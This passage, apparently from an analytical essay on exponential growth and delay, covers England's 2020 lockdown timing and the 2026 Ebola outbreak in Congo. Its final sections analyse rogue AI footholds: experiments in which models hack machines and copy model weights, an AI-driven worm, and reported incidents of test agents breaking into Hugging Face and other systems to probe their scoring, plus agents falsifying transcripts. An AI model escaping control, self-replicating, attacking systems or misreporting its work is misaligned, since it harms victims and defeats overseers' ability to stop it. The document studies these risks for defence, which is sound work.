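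Wood and colleagues' second example of a pessimistic forecast is from December 2021, when Omicron was spreading. Government modellers advised that early restrictions could prevent dangerous pressure on hospitals. Ministers decided against another lockdown, and far fewer patients needed hospital beds than the most prominent projections had suggested. One of the less prominent scenarios did include the real outcome, and it assumed that Omicron was only a tenth as severe as the previous variant. Overestimating severity therefore seems to have been the main error, so the example is less relevant to how fast infections grow during a delay.

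### The harm done by a longer lockdown

Wood and colleagues think the failure to count harm from the restrictions matters more than the date of the peak. They assume that the British measures saved at most 3 million years of life and cost about £1 trillion in borrowing and lost economic activity. That is more than £300,000 for each year of life, over ten times the roughly £30,000 that the health service will normally pay for a new treatment.

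Nicholas Irons objected to blaming the restrictions for losses that the virus would have caused anyway, as people avoided shops and restaurants and many workers fell ill. He cited an American study in which government policies explained only 60% of the fall in employment in spring 2020.

The economic cost of lockdown, whatever the correct total, is a weaker objection to locking down early than to locking down late. If Arnold and colleagues are right that an earlier lockdown could have ended after 35 days, it would have saved more lives and done less economic harm. Oliver Johnson similarly argues that a lockdown's benefit shrinks as infections fall, while its economic cost keeps growing at about the same rate, so a short, strict lockdown may be better than a long one.

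This depends on the government being able to reopen without starting another wave. A smaller first wave would have left fewer people immune, so the government would have needed better testing or some lasting reduction in contacts. Arnold and colleagues did not model what would have happened after the shorter lockdown ended.

### The regulator's letter in 2026

According to the executive summary of Hallett's November 2025 report, "modelling has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Newspapers widely repeated the number.

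In *Letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation dated 19 February 2026*, Ed Humpherson (2026) complained to the Inquiry about how it had presented this modelling. Humpherson heads the office, which checks whether British public bodies use statistics properly. The office was concerned that the Inquiry had expressed too much certainty, but it did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about the timing of the lockdown.

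In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, admitted that the word "established" was too definitive. The main report had estimated that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths, but staff lost the uncertainty when they condensed 800 pages into a short summary. Connah promised stricter checks on statistics in the summaries of later reports.

The Inquiry kept its finding that the government should have locked down a week earlier, which would have saved many thousands of lives. Connah wrote that Hallett had based this finding on all the written and oral evidence and had used the model only as an illustration. Connah also discussed the week of voluntary restrictions before the lockdown, which Knock and colleagues' estimate took into account, although their paper had not made this clear. The regulator had since checked this with Neil Ferguson, who gave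 the Inquiry the modelling evidence.

Connah's defence is reasonable for the finding, which does not depend on a precise number of deaths. But the Inquiry could have avoided the dispute by writing "between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths, according to one model" in its summary. The regulator's complaint also matters for the next emergency, because officials who remember 23,000 as established fact may expect the same benefit from acting a week earlier against a disease that spreads at a different speed.

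### How the benefit depends on growth in the final week

A simple calculation helps compare the competing views. Suppose that infections fall by 25% a week during a lockdown, which matches Arnold and colleagues' factor of 0.96 a day, and that they would multiply by G in the week before it. If the lockdown starts a week earlier, infections multiply by 0.75 that week instead of G, so every later week has 0.75/G times as many infections, a cut of 1 − 0.75/G.

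| Infections in the week before the lockdown | Cut from locking down a week earlier |
|---|---|
| Multiply by 3.8 (growth of 21% a day) | 80% |
| Multiply by 1.5 (growth of 6% a day) | 50% |
| Stay level | 25% |
| Fall by 10% | 17% |
| Fall by 25%, as fast as in lockdown | None |

The calculation counts only infections from that week onwards and assumes that the lockdown works equally well whenever it starts. Growth of 6% a day gives a result close to Knock and colleagues' 48%. If infections had already stopped growing, as Wood and colleagues believe, the cut would still be about a quarter, or more than 10,000 deaths in a wave of 48,600. The benefit disappears only if people had already reduced their contacts as much as they did under the lockdown, and none of the researchers claims that.

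Researchers can be fairly confident that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, but not that it would have halved them. The size of the benefit depends on how fast infections were doubling during the week of delay. In a new outbreak, officials would need to estimate the doubling time again rather than reuse a percentage reduction in deaths from 2020.

It is much harder to tell which measure reduced infections. The British government introduced all its main measures within eleven days, and people were also changing their behaviour on their own. A fatal infection can take two to five weeks to kill, so the daily death figures blur the effects of these changes together. Ministers who had wanted to act on 10 March could not have learned from any of these estimates whether strong advice alone would have been enough.

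## 2026: the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2026, Ebola spread for about three months before anyone identified it. British ministers in March 2020 at least had case counts, though the counts were out of date and their advisers had the growth rate wrong. The DRC government declared the outbreak on 15 May. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases, 6,209 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger.

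### From the first infection to the first positive test

The first known patient was a health worker from Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, who fell ill around 24 April. On 5 May the WHO heard of an unknown illness there with a high death rate. On 14 May the national laboratory found an ebolavirus in 8 of 13 samples, and a day later it identified the species as Bundibugyo. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, count 20 days from the health worker's first symptoms to the first positive test.

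The health worker had almost certainly caught the virus from another person, so the outbreak had begun earlier. On 10 August, Mohamed Janabi, the WHO's regional director for Africa, announced that genetic sequencing put the start in February (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026). Viruses pick up mutations at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between samples give an approximate date for their common ancestor.

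allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) quotes a Red Cross report that fear had been widespread in Mongbwalu since 30 March, after a series of deaths with high fever, vomiting and nosebleeds. Nobody has confirmed that the people who died had Ebola.

The outbreak may have begun as early as January. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated outbreaks that started from one infection and kept those that reached a given number of deaths by 24 May. If 50 people had actually died by then, the first infection most likely happened around 19 February. If 200 had died, the best estimate was 29 January, and half of the simulations kept for that number started between 9 January and 18 February.

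Estimates of the outbreak's size also point to an early start. In *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from reported deaths and, separately, from the number of infected travellers who had reached Uganda. They estimated that the DRC had had between 280 and 2,520 cases by 27 May, when laboratories had confirmed only 125. A single infection on 19 February would lead to that many cases if they doubled every 9 to 12 days. If the first infection had been on 24 April, cases would have had to double every 3 to 4 days, which is implausibly fast for Ebola.

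A lag from 19 February to 14 May is 84 days long. If cases doubled every 10 days, the outbreak grew about 340-fold in that time.

### Why nobody identified the virus sooner

Local laboratories were mostly using tests for Zaire ebolavirus, the species behind most of the country's earlier outbreaks. WHO (2026) warned that GeneXpert, an automated testing system, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Doctors could therefore have wrongly ruled out Ebola after a negative result. Bundibugyo had caused only two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012.

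Doctors also mistook early cases for malaria or typhoid. All three diseases can start with fever, fatigue and muscle pain, but malaria and typhoid are far more common in Ituri, so a doctor who assumes malaria will usually be right. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, blamed a "critically low" level of suspicion among local health workers. By early May the criticism was fair, because four health workers at Mongbwalu's main hospital had died within four days.

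Inexperience at the national level is a poor explanation for why doctors missed the epidemic in March. This was the country's 17th Ebola outbreak, and the country had ended the previous one, in another province, in December 2025 after 64 cases. Conflict in Ituri probably mattered more, since investigators had more difficulty travelling and sending samples safely. ABC News also reports strikes by unpaid health workers, but describes them as a problem for the response in August, so they help explain why the epidemic kept spreading after May rather than why it was missed at first.

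Cuts to foreign aid may have slowed detection. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about 83% of programmes at USAID, the American aid agency, which had paid for disease surveillance and sample transport in eastern DRC. Mirugwe (2026), in *The cost of blind spots*, considers it likely that these cuts slowed detection but calls the evidence circumstantial. No published data show which posts or laboratory contracts in the affected areas ended, or whether detection there was slower after the cuts than before.

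Mirugwe points out that African countries took a median of 8 days to detect outbreaks of all kinds between 2017 and 2019, with an interquartile range of 2 to 28 days. A 20-day lag is within that range, so the comparison suggests an unusual delay only if the outbreak began in February or March. Long lags also occurred while USAID was still operating. In Uganda in 2022, health workers took about six weeks to detect an outbreak of Sudan virus, another rare species. According to *The geography of waiting*, 26 of the first 43 patients had gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system.

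### How fast the epidemic grew

The table gives confirmed cases in the DRC. Counts up to 30 June come from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026), which compiles the national situation reports. Later counts come from the WHO's regular updates. Each doubling time assumes a constant growth rate between the two counts.

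| Period | Total confirmed cases | New cases per day | Doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 29 May | 8 to 263 | 17 | 3 days |
| 29 May to 30 June | 263 to 1,406 | 36 | 13 days |
| 30 June to 15 July | 1,406 to 2,124 | 48 | 25 days |
| 15 to 30 July | 2,124 to 3,605 | 99 | 20 days |
| 30 July to 12 August | 3,605 to 4,665 | 82 | 35 days |
| 12 to 26 August | 4,665 to 5,794 | 81 | 45 days |
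| 26 August to 17 November | 5,794 to 11,613 | 70 | 83 days |
| 17 November to 2 December | 11,613 to 12,550 | 62 | 134 days |

The doubling time of 3 days in May mostly reflects laboratories catching up with existing infections. On 27 May there were 906 suspected cases, and 126 of the 774 samples collected were still untested. Extrapolating from the 3-day figure on 29 May would have given more than 400,000 cases by 30 June, when there were 1,406. In March 2020, British advisers had made the opposite mistake of underestimating growth.

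Officials changed what they counted, which makes the figures harder to compare. On 27 May the total was 1,031 suspected or confirmed cases. The situation reports then stopped including suspected cases, and on 3 June the total was 381 confirmed cases. Comparing the two totals makes it look as if the outbreak shrank by almost two-thirds in a week. On 22 July officials added older cases they had missed. This exaggerates growth in the second half of July, although the WHO judged that most of the increase was real.

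Some widely reported totals were also a few days old. ABC News gave 4,200 confirmed cases on 10 August, but the WHO (2026) counted 4,665 two days later, when laboratories were confirming about 100 a day. On 17 November, the WHO's Director-General told its Emergency Committee that there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). The WHO's count for that day was 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths.

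The doubling time of a running total gets longer even when new cases arrive at a steady pace, so the number of new cases per day is a better guide to the later months. That number rose until late July and then levelled off, so the reported epidemic was no longer growing exponentially. Extending the August figures in a straight line gives about 13,700 cases by 2 December, which is 9% too many. Extending August's doubling time of 45 days gives more than 26,000. But the number of tests may have limited the number of confirmed cases, and cases could have risen and fallen in the autumn without this showing in the 83-day average.

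Projections that assumed the epidemic would soon level off were too low. Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted curves to the data up to 14 July and extended them to 14 January 2027. In two scenarios, growth slowed towards a limit and cases reached 2,435 and 3,508. The confirmed total passed both figures by 30 July. The third scenario added 47.6 cases a day and reached 10,839, which the epidemic passed by mid-November. The researchers presented these as scenarios for planning, not predictions, and warned that one of the curves had already proved too low in four tests on earlier data. A forecaster who understands compounding can therefore still underestimate an epidemic by expecting it to end too soon.

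### A response beyond its containment threshold

In August, health authorities reported that 60 to 70% of new cases were outside the group of contacts they were monitoring. Contact tracers watch people who may be infected and isolate them as soon as they fall ill, so they could isolate at most 30 to 40% of new patients this early. Even if isolation stopped all transmission from 40% of patients, the outbreak would shrink only if R, the average number of people each patient infects, was below about 1.7 without isolation. Teams could find the other patients later, but those patients had more time to infect their families and nurses.

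The official follow-up rate rose from 21% of listed contacts on 21 May to 84% on 12 August, but the lists were too short. On 15 July, WHO (2026) recorded 12,693 contacts under the standard 21 days of monitoring and 969 confirmed cases in the previous 21 days, or about 13 contacts per case. Uganda listed about 42 per case in the same epidemic, and Nigeria followed about 45 per case in 2014. At Uganda's ratio, the DRC would have needed to monitor about 40,000 people.

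The response expanded, and teams saw almost twice as many contacts on 12 August as on 1 July. But new cases per day also rose by about 70%, so the extra staff did little more than keep up. "We are chasing the virus, the virus is ahead of us," Janabi told reporters. Insecurity limited the response too, in addition to shortages of money and staff. The WHO recorded 12 attacks on health care between 17 May and 12 August, and in November it named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Bundibugyo also had no approved vaccine, so health workers could not vaccinate the people around each case the way they had in the DRC's 2018 to 2020 epidemic.

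Many patients were never isolated. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. An Ebola patient who dies at home can infect relatives throughout the illness and during the burial.

This is strong evidence that the epidemic was above its containment threshold in the summer. In the simple model with a fixed response capacity, such an outbreak keeps accelerating, but reported new cases levelled off from August. The larger response, greater caution among residents and a limit on testing could each explain this, and national totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

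Uganda contained its outbreak of the same virus, declaring it over on 28 July after 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them in people infected abroad. The *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* found that Uganda took 6 days to detect the virus and 2 more to complete its first response. Uganda had advantages besides speed. All its cases were in and around the capital, where no armed conflict kept health workers away, and most of its patients arrived after the alarm was raised, when doctors knew which virus to test for.

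### What earlier detection might have saved

There were several chances to identify the virus sooner. The table shows how much the outbreak grew between each one and the first positive test on 14 May, for the range of doubling times McCabe and colleagues considered plausible.

| Earlier chance to test for Bundibugyo | Days before 14 May | Delay factor, doubling every 14 days | Every 10 days | Every 7 days |
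|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May, the WHO hears of an unknown illness | 9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 24 April, the first known patient falls ill | 20 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 30 March, deaths alarm people in Mongbwalu | 45 | 9.3 | 23 | 86 |

If cases doubled every 10 days, McCabe and colleagues' estimate for 27 May implies that there had been only about 5 to 45 cases by 30 March. Nigeria stopped its 2014 outbreak after 20 cases. Contacts are harder to trace in Ituri than in Lagos, but the task would have been similar in size.

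As in 1918, an earlier response need not reduce the final toll by the full delay factor. Mooring and colleagues' simulations give some idea of the effect over three months. They assumed that from 24 May health workers isolated 70% of patients, on average two days after symptoms began. With 50 deaths by that date, about 6% of simulated outbreaks reached 10,000 cases by 22 August; with 200 deaths, 42% did. Mooring and colleagues compare a higher starting number to a later response, and going from 50 to 200 deaths takes two doublings, or about 20 days. They attribute the danger mainly to the outbreak's size when laboratories confirmed it, and found no sign that R was unusually high.

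These percentages are uncertain. With 20% of patients isolated and 50 deaths at the start, 85% of the simulations reached 10,000 cases by 22 August, but the confirmed total on 26 August was 5,794. Health workers may have isolated more than 20% of patients, and laboratories certainly missed some cases. The model also left out changes in behaviour, as did the highest Ebola forecasts of 2014.

### The role of exponential growth bias

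Exponential growth bias can hardly explain the lag before 14 May, because nobody had a series of case counts to project. A test that could detect Bundibugyo would have helped far more than a better understanding of exponential growth.

Officials then acted quickly, while case counts were still small. The government declared the outbreak a day after the first positive test, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. In 2014, the WHO declared an emergency four and a half months after it first reported the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

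The bias may have mattered more in the following months. In June, Mooring and colleagues warned that the response might need resources on the scale used in West Africa, and on 1 August the WHO was still calling for a substantial expansion. Donors who expected cases to rise linearly would have seen less need to hurry. But tight budgets or the danger of working in Ituri could also have caused the shortfall, and there is no record of how many cases donors expected.

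The bias could also have affected how much governments and donors spent on surveillance years earlier. People who underestimate growth will also underestimate the benefit of being warned a month sooner, much as the students in Schonger and Sele's study underestimated the benefit of slowing an outbreak. It is unknown whether this affects real health budgets. Even without the bias, a ministry with little money had a reason not to equip remote laboratories for a virus that had caused two known outbreaks in nearly twenty years.

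## 2023 to 2026: what a rogue AI foothold is and what has been observed

A rogue AI would need computers to run on, much as Ebola needs people to infect. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of billions of numbers that does nothing until a computer with enough memory loads it. A rogue AI's foothold is the machines, accounts and money it holds at a given time, and the copies of it running on those machines. If those copies used their resources to get more machines and start more copies, the foothold could grow exponentially, as an outbreak does.

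### How one copy could become many

The process would begin with a model running somewhere its developer or operator doesn't control. Someone might steal the weights, or the model might copy them out of the company's systems itself. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so no theft is necessary. The running copy would then need more computers. It could rent them with money it earned or stole, or break into other people's. Once it had a new machine, it would transfer its files and start a second copy, and both could repeat the process.

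A rogue AI might gain a foothold just by renting hardware. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, cites Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies. Aguirre imagines a system that arranges to run on a cloud company's hardware, either paying for itself or using the account of a customer who doesn't notice. He says the developer could then no longer switch it off.

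METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was testing for these abilities by 2023. It gave 12 tasks to four simple agents, which were language models connected to software that let them act on a computer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In 2024 METR published a fuller account of what it called rogue replication, in which rogue agents raise money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on hardware. They then spread their copies across hidden groups of computers that authorities would struggle to find. The agents would have to compete with human criminals for the money and evade attempts to shut them down, but METR saw no decisive barrier to large-scale growth.

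A copy of an AI agent doesn't have to include the model's weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents, such as the popular OpenClaw, whose character and instructions fit into about 50 kilobytes of text files. A model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 13 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, or 260,000 times as much. The text files are far easier to move, but an agent that relies on a company's model stops working if the company closes the agent's account.

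### Replication in the laboratory

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can replicate themselves. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, running on new machines and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of them and were improving quickly, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

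By May 2026 some models could complete the whole sequence on practice targets. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and the later Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0%, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of Qwen, a model anyone can download, rather than their own. A small version of Qwen that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) also reached 33%.

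If a copy succeeds in a share p of its attempts and makes k attempts before someone removes it, it produces pk new copies on average. This makes pk a rough equivalent of the reproduction number, R, and the population grows only if pk is above 1. That takes at least 17 attempts per copy at a success rate of 6%, four at 33% and two at 81%.

p would be lower on real networks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and directed them to deliberately vulnerable systems. Defenders would also reduce k by finding copies early.

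*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies would keep spreading. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Earlier worms could exploit only the flaws their makers had chosen in advance, but this one used a freely available language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in each run, in chains of up to seven generations. More than half of its attempts to take control of a machine failed, but other copies could try the same machine again.

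The network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Most had no GPU and relied on other machines to run the model. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied that computing power from a shared pool, so a worm that had to find its own might have spread more slowly. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new GPU machine and started a copy there in 22 of 32 attempts.

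In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, asked whether a rogue AI could run without powerful hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a short book.

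Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Even a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time would complete all ten in only about 35% of attempts. The experiments therefore did not show a single model both running on cheap household devices and spreading among them unaided.

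In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, calling the spreading test "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software had started the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman agree the missing passwords make their result an upper bound. Zhou and Freeman still expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

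### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

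About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the software that scored their tasks worked. METR found that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Many of the agents' runs had stopped on 12 July, but METR could not find out why.

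The news led Anthropic to review its own test runs. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company checked more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July.

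In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

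| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days and 10 days from the start |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April (the earliest) | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September (to the Australian government) | 2 to 4 months |

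Part of each gap is the delay in detecting the incident, and part may be the time a company took to investigate and decide what to disclose. The gap was shortest in the Hugging Face incident, where the victim detected the attack itself.

The number of known incidents does not reliably show whether incidents are becoming more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count as 44, but that count includes agents that only faked their results. Companies also searched harder after July and found older cases, much as laboratories did in the first weeks after the DRC declared its Ebola outbreak.

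Some security experts object to calling these systems rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that OpenAI's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also advises OpenAI on risk, called the Hugging Face attack a case of negligence. Both may be right about the cause, but the agents were still acting outside OpenAI's control and against its intentions, and a growing foothold would be dangerous even if it came from careless training.

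### No documented case of sustained growth

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a self-sustaining, growing population of rogue AI systems. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between systems that break into other computers, break out of a test environment, escape completely or infiltrate an organisation from within. On 9 October, Sourbut thought only break-ins and breakouts had happened. Three days later, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

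The agents that attacked Hugging Face briefly had a small foothold, with stolen credentials and access to some of the company's servers. But they depended on OpenAI for computing power. Their number rose because OpenAI launched more of them on 10 and 11 July and because agents already running discovered the message board. A self-sustaining population would have kept growing after OpenAI's test runs ended.

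The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence about recent months than about early 2026. Disclosure can come up to four months after an incident, so a small population that started in September might still be unknown to the public. Records can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Millions of copies would be much harder to overlook, because they would need a lot of computing power that somebody has to pay for.

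### Why the growth rate is uncertain

Epidemiologists usually estimate a growth rate from a series of case counts. No such series exists for a rogue AI, and its growth rate would depend on how it obtained resources.

If copies had to cover their costs from their earnings, as in METR's scenario, growth would depend on a narrow margin between income and expenses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run and needs $100 to set up another. Its surplus pays for a new copy every 10 days, so the growth rate r is 0.10 per day and the number of copies doubles about every 7 days. If income fell by 8%, to $55, the growth rate would halve and the doubling time would rise to about 14 days. If income fell by more than 17%, to below $50, the copies could not cover their running costs and their number would shrink.

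Guan and colleagues' experiment is the best available measurement of how copies might spread by breaking into computers. The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line and then slowed, rather than growing exponentially. The worm took about five days to reach half the network of 33 machines, which is about four doublings from a single machine. Anyone who assumed exponential growth would calculate a doubling time of 30 hours and expect about 50 infected machines after a week, more than the network contained. A linear forecast gives 23, close to the actual average of 20.4, so the usual bias towards linear forecasts would have made predictions more accurate here. But a network this small soon runs out of easy targets, so the experiment can't show whether growth would have been exponential on the internet.

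Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. No such system exists yet, and "days" could mean very different growth rates. In one week, a foothold would grow 11-fold if it doubled every 2 days and 2.6-fold if it doubled every 5 days.

Growth could also come in jumps. A rogue AI that gained control of one large cloud account might start thousands of copies in an afternoon and then none for a month. The message board of July 2026 grew unevenly for a similar reason, though its members were not copying themselves. It grew from one agent to more than 50 in a few hours, which is more than five doublings, but the next four or five doublings took several days. If it had kept growing at the first evening's rate, its membership would have exceeded the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's experiment within a day.

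A shortage of hardware could stop growth. The 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 TV boxes, so a million infected boxes would hold about 67,000 copies, each producing less than one word per second. A count of infected devices would therefore greatly overstate what that foothold could do. The most powerful models need a data centre, where the owner is likely to notice a large unexplained load. A foothold has a maximum size, as an epidemic does in the logistic model, but nobody knows what that size is.

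The copies might also get better at spreading. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies in Anthropic's tests, the success rate for setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If each copy gets two attempts and setup is the only obstacle, a 45% success rate would produce an average of 0.9 new copies and the population would die out, but an 84% rate would produce 1.7 and the population would grow. An estimate of growth based on the first few copies would then be too low. Patches and closed accounts would lower the growth rate, so it could change within days.

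### Fast growth or quick removal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also warned that a network of such agents could cause billions of dollars in damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator of the attack, writing in a personal capacity, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. People who expect fast growth argue mainly that models have improved quickly and that no central switch could turn off copies running on many people's machines.

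John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Laboratory evidence of this had appeared in May and June, but not for the strongest models copying their own weights. His stronger objection was that the most capable models need huge data centres, so few places in the world could host them.

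A weaker model can run on many more machines. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment needed only one GPU, of a class that has sold millions of units in the past four years. So a rogue AI faces a trade-off between a capable model that few machines can run and a less capable one that could spread widely but fails more often. This trade-off becomes less severe each year as smaller models improve. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon a model that fits on ordinary hardware will be able to spread across defended networks.

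*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that such a worm could survive the removal of its first server, but argues that defenders could still stop its spread with ordinary security measures: dividing up networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching flaws. Guan and colleagues largely agree, and add that a worm that takes five days to reach half of a defenceless network gives defenders more time than older worms did, though faster hardware will shorten that period.

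Removal might be slow even when a remedy exists, as it was with WannaCry, a worm without any AI. In 2017 WannaCry disabled hundreds of thousands of computers within days through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. An AI worm would be harder to stop with a single patch because it could try other flaws. In the experiment, the AI worm took control of machines through three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Large companies can respond quickly, but Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to update their software.

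Removal would also have to be nearly complete. In Guan and colleagues' design, surviving copies can infect a cleaned machine again, so a defender who clears 90% of a network and then stops may have to start over. Near-complete removal would be achievable inside one company, where a single security team controls every machine, but much harder across millions of household devices, such as TV boxes, whose owners have no reason to check what else is running on them.

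## What a week of delay would mean for the response to a growing AI foothold

Nobody has yet measured a rogue AI foothold that grew on its own, so any calculation of the effect of delay has to use invented numbers. The calculation can show which quantities would matter most to people responding to a real foothold, but it can't predict what would happen.

### 100 copies and a team that removes 1,000 a day

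Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI has 100 running copies, their number doubles every 7 days, and responders can find and shut down at most 1,000 copies a day. The foothold passes its containment threshold when it adds copies faster than responders can remove them. This happens at about 10,100 copies, after 47 days. If the number doubles every 3 days, it happens at about 4,330 copies, after 16 days.

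| Assumed doubling time | Containment threshold | Time to reach it from 100 copies | Copies after a one-week delay | Time left after the delay | Time gained by doubling capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4,330 copies | 16 days | 504 | 9 days | 3 days |
| 7 days | 10,100 copies | 47 days | 200 | 40 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 43,300 copies | 263 days | 118 | 256 days | 30 days |

The harm from a week's delay depends on when the delay happens. With a 3-day doubling time, responders who start on day 7 face about 500 copies and clear them in half a day. If they start on day 14, they face 2,540 and need almost four days, because new copies keep appearing while they work. By day 21 there are 12,800 copies, which add nearly 3,000 a day, and the responders never catch up. An official who had waited from day 7 to day 14 without much harm could easily conclude that another week was safe.

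As in an outbreak, doubling the team's capacity makes up for a delay of one doubling time. If the foothold doubles every 7 days, that covers a week's delay, but if it doubles every 3 days, the team would need about five times its original capacity.

Misjudging the starting number matters less than misjudging the growth rate. If responders believe there are 100 copies when there are 200, they have one doubling time less to respond than they think. If they believe the number doubles every 7 days when it doubles every 3, they have about 30 days less.

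When growth is slow, a week's delay makes little difference. If the number of copies doubles every 30 days, the delay adds 18 to the original 100. Growth might also be linear, as it roughly was for the AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested. A foothold that gained 20 copies a day would grow from 100 to 240 in a week, and the response team could remove them all within hours. If copies could not earn enough to pay for new ones, there might be no growth, and officials could take time to investigate. However, even 100 copies could do serious damage if some were inside a hospital's network.

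### Detection, attribution, decision and execution

Responders have to detect the copies, work out that they are AI agents, find out whose model they run on, and decide what to do before they can shut them down. They would have 16 days for all of this, including the shutdown, in the fast case and 47 days in the slow one.

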